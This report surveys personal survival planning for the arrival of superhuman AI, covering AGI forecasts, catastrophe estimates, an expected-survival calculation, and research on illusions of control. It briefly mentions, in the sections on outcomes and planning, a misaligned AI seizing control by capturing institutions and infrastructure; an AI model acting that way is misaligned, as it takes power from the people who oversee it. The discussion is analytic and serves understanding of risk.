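# Personal survival strategies for the approach of superhuman AI

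## What it means to survive the transition, and who says it can be planned for

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and some of their researchers expect success within years. A small literature covers how individuals might survive its arrival. The advice includes careful driving, stored food, larger savings, a second citizenship, and cryonics (preserving a person at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival). Critics reply that this advice is mostly irrelevant, because the machines will either make everyone safe and rich or kill everyone. Both camps take much of their vocabulary from two papers, published in 1965 and 1993.

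### Good, Vinge and the basic terms

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

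An intelligence explosion now means rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors. Small pieces of this process exist. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, which proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes, but cautions that this does not amount to self-sustaining acceleration. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about the risks, the timing and whether such an explosion is possible at all.

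In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author estimate that the hardware available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the models need about a tenth as much computing power to run each year. Together these trends allow 25 times as many AI "researchers" each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once the AI effort equals the human one, total effort would grow at close to the AI rate, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. This calculation assumes that the trends of early 2025 continue up to that point and past it. MacAskill and his co-author also concede that fields which depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less, which is a problem for anyone counting on AI to deliver new medicine quickly.

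Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, addressed the consequences that Good had not discussed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people's existing models of the world would stop working once superhuman minds drove progress. He called that point the Singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In this report, the word means a period in which AI drives change so fast that nobody can predict life afterwards from life before.

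Vernor Vinge's paper, subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", is about the survival of the species, and it proposes research projects rather than personal strategies: chess teams that pair people with computers, better interfaces, and links between nerves and silicon. The closest he came to a rule of personal conduct was one he remembered hearing from Good, to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you, and he added that most of his friends did not believe in it. He thought that physical extinction was possible and that, in the best case, people could have immortality. Those two prospects explain most of the later interest in personal survival.

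Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend, the opposite of Good's docile machine. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches educated humans across cognitive tasks. Forecasters like to predict when AGI will arrive because it is easier to define than superintelligence, but it is only a milestone within the transition. The transition is the period from now until superhuman AI exists and its effects on human life have settled.

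### Three meanings of survival, four outcomes

Writers on the subject use "survive" in three senses. The first is staying alive. The second is keeping one's livelihood and freedom, and it dominates advice such as Todd's (2024) on savings, investments and citizenship in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes the underlying worry that societies will lose part of their incentive to care about people when AI can replace human labour. Someone could stay healthy throughout the transition and still not survive in this sense. The third is being brought back after death. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, a post on LessWrong (a forum where AI risk is a major topic), treats cryonics as a way for a dying cancer patient to survive, and imagines that a civilisation that outlived an AI catastrophe might bring back billions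 of the dead.

Staying alive is the main measure here because anyone can check it, good statistics exist for most ordinary threats to it, and a livelihood is of no use without it. Restoration depends on a technique that nobody has yet performed on a human.

The transition could end in four ways. In the first, AI stalls or spreads so slowly that life goes on much as before. This view is less unusual than it may sound in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of how AI will rank among past technologies by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for lesser ranks, such as that of credit cards.

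A good transition brings abundance and, in hopeful accounts, medicine that greatly extends healthy life. In a survivable disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, a war or a long failure of the power grid, some people die or lose their security and others do not. Extinction kills everyone. A world in which people live under the permanent rule of machines, or of whoever owns them, is harder to classify, because people would stay alive but many might not be glad they had survived.

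### When AGI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that survey in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 2047.

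AI Impacts, a research group, has polled published AI researchers since 2016. It released its latest round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 that date had been 2061. But for a question that sounds nearly the same, when every occupation could be automated, the even-odds date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap between the two dates was wider in the 2023 round, at more than 69 years.

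People who write advice for the transition tend to expect it sooner. John-Clark Levin, who wrote *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* in 2026, thinks AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive before 2030 and more than 80% likely before 2037.

There is some reason to expect earlier dates than the survey medians. AI Impacts' answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, had already put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model close to that, at 3 hours 6 minutes. But AI has advanced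 fastest in software, and progress there is weak evidence about the date for every other occupation.

These dates have different implications for someone planning now. A person who is 40 in 2026 will be 44 in 2030, 56 in 2042, 64 in 2050 and, barring a medical revolution, long dead in 2098. If AGI arrives in 2030, ordinary illness probably won't kill them first, and their pension may matter little. If it arrives on one of the later dates, their blood pressure and savings matter a great deal. A 75-year-old would have to live to 91 to reach even 2042. A plan that works only if AGI comes by 2030 therefore relies on the early end of a range that covers most of a century.

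### How likely catastrophe is

The estimates of catastrophe are even harder to use, because they refer to different events. The table lists the AI Impacts survey alongside individual judgements from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and two press reports from September 2026, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

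| Who | Event | Deadline or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate (International Business Times) | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| More than 270 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative (NDTV) | Over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
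| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI (*Will AI kill us all*) | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, as reported (*Will AI kill us all*) | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The figure of 10% appears three times, for three events of very different size, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Ten is a round number that people use when they mean "unlikely, but I would not rule it out". Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, given the AI Impacts question, produced the same figure. Such models learn from what people have written, so their agreement adds little support for it.

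The researchers also disagree more widely than the median suggests. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field disagrees too much for outsiders to defer to a consensus. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think percentages understate the danger of superhuman AI built with present methods.

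For personal planning, the kinds of outcomes included in a risk estimate matter more than the total probability. The AI Impacts question combines human extinction with humanity's loss of power, so its 10% is not the chance that a given reader dies. The MIT figure includes events that nearly everyone on Earth would survive, and an event that causes $100 billion in losses might kill no one. Two people could both say "10% catastrophe" and have opposite reasons to prepare, if one is thinking of a pandemic and the other of human extinction.

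### Who says it can be planned for

Personal advice began with health. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage* in 2004 and *Transcend* in 2009, which set out diet and medical programmes meant to keep readers alive until better medicine arrived. The economist James Miller extended the advice to careers, money and cryonics in *Singularity Rising* (2012). All three authors assumed that readers had decades to prepare.

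After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the advice moved to blogs and forums, and the time left to prepare shrank. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, posted practical advice for people worried about AI in 2023. *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?* asked what "plan B" should be if attempts to align AI fail. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI*, a list begun in 2024, says there is little to do except wait, but puts "Stay alive" first. Todd's post of December 2024 covered finances and citizenship, and in August 2025 the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI* brought similar advice to a wider audience. Levin's list followed in 2026. Most of this advice is one person's judgement, posted without review, and the writers rarely have training in medicine or emergency planning.

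The strongest case for trying to survive starts from the fact that everyone now alive will die anyway unless medicine changes. Giving up therefore guarantees the worst result, while people have little to lose by trying. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* compares this to nuclear war, which a sensible person works to prevent while also building a shelter. The case also rests on futures in which only part of humanity dies, and what people did beforehand partly determines who survives.

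A. Nobody, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the bluntest denial that survival can be planned for. The rich have always been able to buy distance from disasters, but an AGI bent on human extinction would leave no refuge, even for a billionaire with a fortified island. Stockpiled food will not stop a machine that can defeat every army. If AI turns out well, the benefits will also reach people who never stockpiled anything.

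That reasoning holds if only those two endings are possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes this "all or nothing" picture and lists dangers that do not depend on misaligned AI, among them new bioweapons, drone swarms and seizure of power by whoever controls the strongest systems. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* adds that even an AI seeking control would not need to kill most people, only to capture or wreck their institutions and infrastructure. These arguments rest on plausibility, since no such AI has existed, and they could be wrong about how much a superhuman system would spare. But it takes no speculation to see that the denial that survival can be planned for has no bearing on someone who dies in a car crash in 2029, before any of this is settled.

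## Estimating how much your own choices can change

Whether preparation is worth the trouble depends on how likely each of the four outcomes is, and on how likely a given person is to live through it. Multiplying these two numbers for each outcome and adding up the results gives that person's overall chance of being alive after the transition:

S = Σ p(i) × s(i)

Here p(i) is the probability of outcome i, and s(i) is the person's chance of surviving if that outcome happens. Exactly one of the four outcomes will happen, so their probabilities add up to 1.

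A private action, such as giving up a motorcycle or storing drinking water, changes s(i) and leaves p(i) alone. (Some people's work may shift the probabilities themselves, which is the subject of a later section.) The survival gain from a private action is:

Survival gain = Σ p(i) × Δs(i)

where Δs(i) is the change in the person's chance of surviving outcome i. Nobody's chance of survival can exceed 1, so in outcome i no private action can gain more than p(i) × (1 − s(i)). Someone who already has a 97% chance of surviving an outcome that is 40% likely can gain at most 1.2 percentage points there, however much they spend.

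### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They are round figures that keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

| Outcome | Probability p(i) | Survival s(i) | Contribution to S | Upper bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 40% | 0.97 | 0.388 | 1.2 points |
| Good transition | 30% | 0.97 | 0.291 | 0.9 points |
| Survivable disaster | 20% | 0.85 | 0.170 | 3.0 points |
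| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Total | 100% | | 0.849 | 15.1 points |

This person has an 84.9% chance of surviving and a 15.1% chance of dying. Extinction accounts for 10 points of that risk, which private precautions can't reduce. (Some writers claim that one person could do something even against a hostile AI, and a later section examines that claim.) Perfect precautions would remove the other 5.1 points, raising the chance of survival to 90%.

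The person could prepare for disasters, which would raise their chance of surviving one from 0.85 to 0.87. This adds 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, to their overall chance of survival. Better health habits and safer driving would instead raise their chance of survival under little change or a good transition from 0.97 to 0.975, which adds 0.70 × 0.005 = 0.0035, or 0.35 points. Disaster preparation gains slightly more because, although a disaster is fairly unlikely, the chance of surviving one has much more room to improve.

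A small shift in the probabilities reverses the order. Disaster preparation improves survival four times as much as the health habits do (0.02 against 0.005), so it ranks higher only if a disaster is more than a quarter as likely as little change and a good transition combined. If the probability of extinction stays at 10%, the two are equal when the probability of a disaster is 18%.

| Little change | Good transition | Disaster | Extinction | Gain from disaster preparation | Gain from health habits |
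|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.40 points | 0.35 points |
| 42% | 30% | 18% | 10% | 0.36 points | 0.36 points |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.20 points | 0.40 points |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |
| 20% | 15% | 10% | 55% | 0.20 points | 0.175 points |

The last row raises the probability of extinction to 55% and halves the probability of every other outcome. Both gains also halve, so their order stays the same. Two people who disagree sharply about how likely extinction is can therefore agree on what to do first, though the more pessimistic one will expect to gain less from it.

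The guesses about Δs(i) matter at least as much. Good health presumably helps in a disaster too. If the health habits add 0.005 to survival in a disaster, their gain rises to 0.45 points and they overtake disaster preparation. Some precautions do harm in outcomes they aren't meant for. Moving to a remote farmhouse might add 0.03 to survival in a disaster, a gain of 0.6 points. But longer drives and slower ambulances might reduce survival by 0.01 under little change and a good transition, a loss of 0.7 points. The move would then leave the person slightly worse off.

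Age can matter more than all of this. For a 75-year-old with a 0.60 chance of living through little change or a good transition, the upper bound for those two outcomes rises from 2.1 points to 28. Ordinary medicine then matters most in the calculation, almost regardless of what the person believes about AI.

### Kaufman's argument for planning around modest AI

Jeff Kaufman's *Personal AI Planning* (2024) explains why he planned for serious changes from AI in his work on detecting pathogens but mostly ignored them at home. He thought these changes could come within two to five years, yet he saved for retirement, booked dance performances a year or more ahead, and used past utility prices to decide on solar panels. He reasoned that most scenarios with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad, and "if we all become rich, or dead", it won't matter who saved or invested more shrewdly.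 Private decisions have their largest effects if AI turns out to be "only as transformative as the internet has been".

Kaufman sets Δs(i) to roughly zero in a good transition and in extinction. He doesn't treat survivable disasters separately, so the only scenario left to plan for is the one in which little changes. Given those assumptions, his reasoning is sound, and it corrects the common mistake of planning for the most likely outcome instead of the outcomes in which one's choices make a difference. Someone who gives the little-change scenario only a 10% chance might still be right to plan mainly for it.

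The argument assumes, though, that everyone fares alike within each extreme. In a good transition they would not, because a person has to be alive when the new medicine arrives to benefit from it. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, a cure for ageing that arrived a year later would come too late for another 62 million people. In the worked example, the health habits gain 0.20 points under little change and 0.15 under a good transition, so Kaufman's shortcut would leave out almost half of their value.

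It would leave out far more if the person counted years of life instead of survival alone. Bostrom, a philosopher, assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. After a good transition they would have about 1,400, because rejuvenation would hold everyone's death rate near that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. He uses these figures to ask how soon society should build superintelligence, but they also fit the personal calculation. If a survivor gets 1,400 years after a good transition and 40 years after little change or a disaster, the health habits add 0.30 × 0.005 × 1,400 = 2.1 expected years from the good transition and 0.08 from little change. Disaster preparation adds 0.16. The good transition, in which private choices supposedly don't matter, therefore accounts for 96% of the benefit of staying healthy.

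The 1,400-year figure is speculative, and the ranking also depends on other assumptions. If people who survive a disaster have a better than 37% chance of reaching the same medicine later, disaster preparation ranks first again. The difference between 1,400 years and 40 also matters less to someone who cares less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom tries, and with constant death rates, 1,400 years are worth about 33 and 40 years about 18.

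In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, in which experts and superforecasters estimated global risks up to 2100. Both groups thought a catastrophe with survivors considerably more likely than human extinction. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the population within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a page of questions and answers on AI safety, lists the tournament's medians for AI alone as 12% and 3% from the experts, and 2% and 0.4% from the superforecasters.

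Subtracting one median from another gives a crude estimate of the chance of a survivable AI catastrophe, about 9% on the experts' figures and 1.6% on the superforecasters'. In the worked example, disaster preparation would then gain 0.18 or 0.03 points, compared with 0.20 for the health habits under little change. So the omission matters a good deal if the experts are right, but hardly at all if the superforecasters are. Both figures probably understate the case for preparing. A pandemic that killed 500 million people would fall below the tournament's threshold, and stored supplies are just as useful in disasters unrelated to AI. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT.

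Kaufman's own job fits poorly with his argument. He works on pathogen detection partly because AI makes it easier for adversaries to design and create pathogens, and an engineered pandemic is a survivable disaster. He also lists exceptions where he might plan differently: career choice, the timing of children, putting off some medical treatment, investments, and keeping money accessible. These mostly concern prosperity and timing. He was not writing about how to stay alive, and his argument applies better to retirement saving than to health risks such as high blood pressure.

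### Gain per hour and per dollar

Time and money are limited, so the useful comparison is survival gain per hour and per dollar. A convenient unit for the gain is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. In the worked example, disaster preparation removes 4,000 micromorts and the health habits remove 3,500. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the preparation takes 40 hours and $1,000, and the health habits take 200 hours and $500.

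| Action | Micromorts removed | Per hour | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster preparation | 4,000 | 100 | 4 |
| Health habits | 3,500 | 17.5 | 7 |

Disaster preparation removes more risk per hour, while the health habits remove more per dollar spent. To rank them on a single scale, a person has to put a dollar value on their time. At $20 an hour, disaster preparation costs $1,800 in total and removes 2.2 micromorts per dollar, and the health habits cost $4,500 and remove 0.8. Disaster preparation stays ahead for anyone who values their time at more than about $2.30 an hour. This calculation counts every hour of exercise as a cost, but someone who enjoys running should leave those hours out.

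These ratios also fall as a person does more of the same action. The first week's supply of water is worth more than the tenth, so the right comparison is between the benefits of spending the next hour or dollar on each action. Often the best choice is to do the part of several actions that takes the least time or money.

A person with 50 years left has about 438,000 hours, so one micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death) shortens their expected life by about 26 minutes. If they spend an hour reducing their risk that they would otherwise have enjoyed, they must remove at least 2.3 micromorts to make up for it.

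Forecasters used this method for a real decision in March 2022, when people feared that the war in Ukraine would turn nuclear. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a good track record, combined the judgements of eight forecasters to decide whether people should leave London. The estimate multiplied four numbers:

- a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia in the next month
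- an 18% chance that London would be hit if that happened
- a 25% chance that a well-informed person would fail to get out beforehand
- a 78% chance of dying if a bomb fell on the city

The product is 24 micromorts, or about 10 hours of life for someone with 50 years left. Most people would lose more than that to missed work and hassle if they moved out for a month, so the group did not recommend it.

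### Why small guessed probabilities are fragile

The 10-hour figure is quite uncertain. Individual forecasters' estimates ranged from less than one minute to about two days. Samotsvety left out the highest and lowest forecasts, and including them lowers the combined estimate from 24 micromorts to 3.1.

The group repeated the exercise that autumn. *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk update October 2022* estimates that someone staying in London for the next one to three months would lose 2 to 300 hours of life, a range that reflects a corrected error in how the forecasts were combined. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gave a 0.02% chance of a strike on London. When the forecasters estimated the chance of a strike in October directly, their combined estimate was 0.066%, about three times as high, even though it covered fewer ways the war could escalate. Their individual direct estimates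 differed by up to a factor of a million, from 0.000001% to 1%.

Outsiders disagreed too. In March, Samotsvety put the chance of a strike on London within a month at 0.012%. It compared this with the 3.2% implied by the heavily caveated forecasts of Peter Scoblic, a nuclear expert. With the group's other assumptions unchanged, Scoblic's figure would raise the estimate of lost life from 10 hours to more than 100 days, and staying in London would have been reckless.

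Multiplying uncertain estimates can compound their errors. If each of four factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Evaluating a proposal for surviving AI often means multiplying the chances that a disaster happens, that it spares some people, that the precaution works, and that its owner can reach it.

More skilled forecasters would not necessarily solve the problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability can rest on past frequencies, as with car accidents, or on a dependable model, as with asteroid impacts. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither, so they must rely on judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of good judgement about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster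 who always knows the true probability and a rival who is just as good but never goes below 1%. A 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster from their scores would require around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or around a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. They object to using such probabilities in public policy but allow that they may help private decision-makers. An individual doesn't have to justify a guess to anyone else, but that does not make the guess more accurate.

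Relying on averages is not safe either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes. Very large errors appeared to be far more common than a bell curve would predict, and his simulations show that averages of such numbers may never stabilize. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament left specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before.

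Even the way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The format and the examples changed together, so it is unclear which caused the difference. For anyone writing down their own estimates, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests keeping the same denominator throughout, because people can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger chance than 1 in 500. Estimates in micromorts already share a denominator.

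Forecasts can also err by being too low. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did so in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. They also overestimated progress in climate technology. One miss at 2.3% proves little, since such events should happen about once in 43 times, but it is a reason not to treat a low risk estimate as assurance of safety.

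*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing also carries risks. It also considers an objection called Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities count, anyone who describes a big enough disaster can demand almost anything. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is fair for p(i), but a private action gains only p(i) × Δs(i), which can be tiny even when the disaster is likely. For example, a gadget with a one-in-a-million chance of saving its owner from a disaster that is 10% likely removes a tenth of a micromort, which is worth less than three minutes of life.

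Calculating how likely a disaster must be for preparation to be worthwhile avoids some of the guessing. The 40 hours of disaster preparation in the example raise the chance of surviving a disaster by 0.02. For someone with 50 years to live, and leaving the $1,000 aside, those hours add more expected life than they take if a disaster is more than about 0.5% likely. Many people who disagree about AI could accept that a disaster is at least that likely. But if the preparation really adds only 0.0002, the disaster would have to be 46% likely. Nearly all the forecasts in this section are about the chance of disaster, while the 0.02 is made up. It is also much easier to check whether a water filter works, or whether a family could live on its stores for a month, than to work out when superhuman AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

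When the danger is too hard to estimate reliably, a person can decide in advance what would make them act. In October 2022, Samotsvety doubted that it had a better personal rule than leaving major cities if anyone used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. It expected such an attack to raise the risk about tenfold. A rule like this doesn't require an exact estimate of the danger, but it works only for disasters that give some warning and leave time to move.

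## How beliefs about control distort people's choices

Every calculation of survival gain contains a guess about how much difference an action makes. That is a guess about control, and psychologists have spent fifty years studying how people get such guesses wrong. Their work suggests an argument about preparing for AI:

1. People judge how dangerous something is partly by how much control they feel over it.
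2. The control they feel often differs from the control they have.
3. They therefore put too much effort into some dangers and too little into others.
4. Feelings of control over AI are especially unreliable, so people are probably preparing for it badly.

Experiments can test how beliefs about control affect people's choices, but the argument also depends on how much control anyone has over what AI will do to them, which experiments cannot show.

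Mistakes about control do the most harm when they change how a person ranks their options. In a made-up case, someone has time for only one of two projects. They believe that fortifying their house would raise their chance of survival by 1 percentage point and that treating their high blood pressure would raise it by 0.1. The true figures are 0 and 0.5, so by fortifying the house they give up half a percentage point, or 5,000 micromorts. If they had instead underestimated both projects by the same factor, they would have chosen the treatment.

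### Illusion of control, fatalism and locus of control

An illusion of control is the belief that one's actions affect an outcome more than they do. Fatalism is the belief that one's actions cannot affect an outcome. Unlike an illusion of control, fatalism can be correct. A person is right to think they can't stop an earthquake, but wrong to conclude from this that they can't stop a bookcase from falling on them.

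In 1966 the psychologist Julian Rotter described locus of control, a person's broad expectation about what determines the events of their life. People with an internal locus expect their own conduct to matter most, while people with an external locus expect luck, fate or powerful people to matter more. Rotter's questionnaire asked respondents to choose between paired statements, for example that misfortune comes partly from bad luck or that it comes from people's own mistakes.

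In the 1970s Hanna Levenson separated belief in control by chance from belief in control by powerful others. The distinction is useful for AI because someone who thinks a few companies and governments will decide how the transition goes holds the second belief, and may well be right. People can also feel in control of their own lives and still be fatalists about AI, so a score on a general questionnaire is little help in judging whether a particular belief about AI is mistaken.

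### Feeling in control and taking risks

Drivers and passengers in the same car face the same crash risk, so comparing them tests whether feeling in control changes how much risk people accept. *The effect of perceived control on risk taking* (Horswill and McKenna, 1999) used video simulations to measure the preferences of 96 drivers, half of whom were told to imagine driving and half to imagine riding as passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. The two groups did not differ significantly in following distance, overtaking, or the gaps in traffic they would accept.

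One difference out of four is modest support. If there were no real differences and the four tests were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would appear about 19% of the time. The faster speed also doesn't have to come from an illusion. A driver can brake and a passenger can't, so it is reasonable to accept more speed when driving. The experiment shows that feeling in control can change how much risk people choose, but it doesn't show that they chose badly.

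### Feeling control that isn't there

The standard evidence that people overestimate their control comes from lotteries. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) proposed that people become too confident about a game of chance when it has features of a game of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and personal involvement. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. Langer let 27 of them choose their ticket and assigned tickets to 26 others. Just before the draw, she asked what price they would sell their ticket back for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

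*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes another of her experiments, in which some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Someone who has spent months on a survival plan might cling to it in the same way when a better one comes along.

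The ticket prices are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. People may want more money for a ticket they chose because they like the player on it, or because they would hate to sell it and then see it win, even if they don't believe it is luckier.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the belief itself in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if a computer's random number matched one of theirs. On a nine-point scale, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the third experiment, participants could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on one number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. People also didn't expect to enjoy a chocolate more when they had picked it themselves from a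 tray of identical ones.

In later experiments, a prize was in one of several boxes, and a minority of the people who chose a box rated their own as more likely to hold it. Klusowski and colleagues asked for ratings before the choice as well as after, and found that these people already held this false belief and chose accordingly. Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they think the illusion of control still exists, because real lottery players pick birthdays, or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, in the prior belief that some numbers do better.

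Early success may also create a sense of control. Langer and Jane Roth reported in 1975 that a run of early wins at a chance task made people think they were good at it. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022) and found the effect again, though smaller.

Clark and Wohl also describe research in which people overrated their influence when they acted often and good results were common. Both conditions apply to personal survival. Someone who takes twenty supplements every morning survives nearly every day, as does almost everyone who takes none.

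A false sense of control can soothe people. In one experiment, patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can set off a panic attack. Those who had a dial that supposedly lowered the carbon dioxide panicked less, although the dial had no effect. Such relief has some value to a person who lies awake worrying about AI, but it is not evidence that the strategy that brought it would keep them alive.

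### Having control and doubting it

People had no control over Langer's lotteries, so they could only overestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore varied how much control people really had. Across three studies, people with a great deal of control underestimated it. Collins (2016) describes the task in *The illusion of the illusion of control*. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. They overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%.

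Collins takes this to mean that people have imperfect information about how much control they have, rather than a consistent tendency to overestimate it. He suggests that underestimating control could be a serious error in everyday life, where people can influence a lot.

Researchers have alleged that some of Francesca Gino's other papers contain falsified data, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, Don Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had the raw data. He also reports that a preregistered repeat of the second study largely reproduced the original results. That repeat is now better evidence for the finding than the original studies, at least for the mouse-clicking task.

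If the pattern holds more widely, it matters for how people divide their time. Suppose one precaution removes no risk and another removes 5,000 micromorts, but a person's estimates of both move halfway towards 2,500. The person will think the useless precaution removes 1,250 micromorts and the good one 3,750. They will still rank the two correctly, but if the useless precaution takes less than a third as long as the good one, it will look like the better use of an hour.

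### What Americans did after September 2001

The best-known estimate of deaths from misplaced fear concerns road travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people avoid "dread risks", events that kill many people at once, even when the alternative is more dangerous. His *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) used government data to estimate 353 excess road deaths from October to December 2001. He concluded that more Americans died on the road because they avoided flying than died as passengers on the four hijacked planes.

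*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the analysis. Air travel fell by 20% in October, 17% in November and 12% in December compared with the year before. Driving rose, at first most sharply on the rural interstates that people use for long trips. The increase faded after about a year.

| Period | Change in miles driven on all roads, from a year earlier | Change on rural interstates |
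|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

In each of the twelve months after the attacks, fatal road crashes exceeded the average of the previous five years. Gigerenzer allowed for a slight rise that had begun before September and counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes, which he converted to 1,595 deaths. That is about six times the 256 people he counts as killed on the planes.

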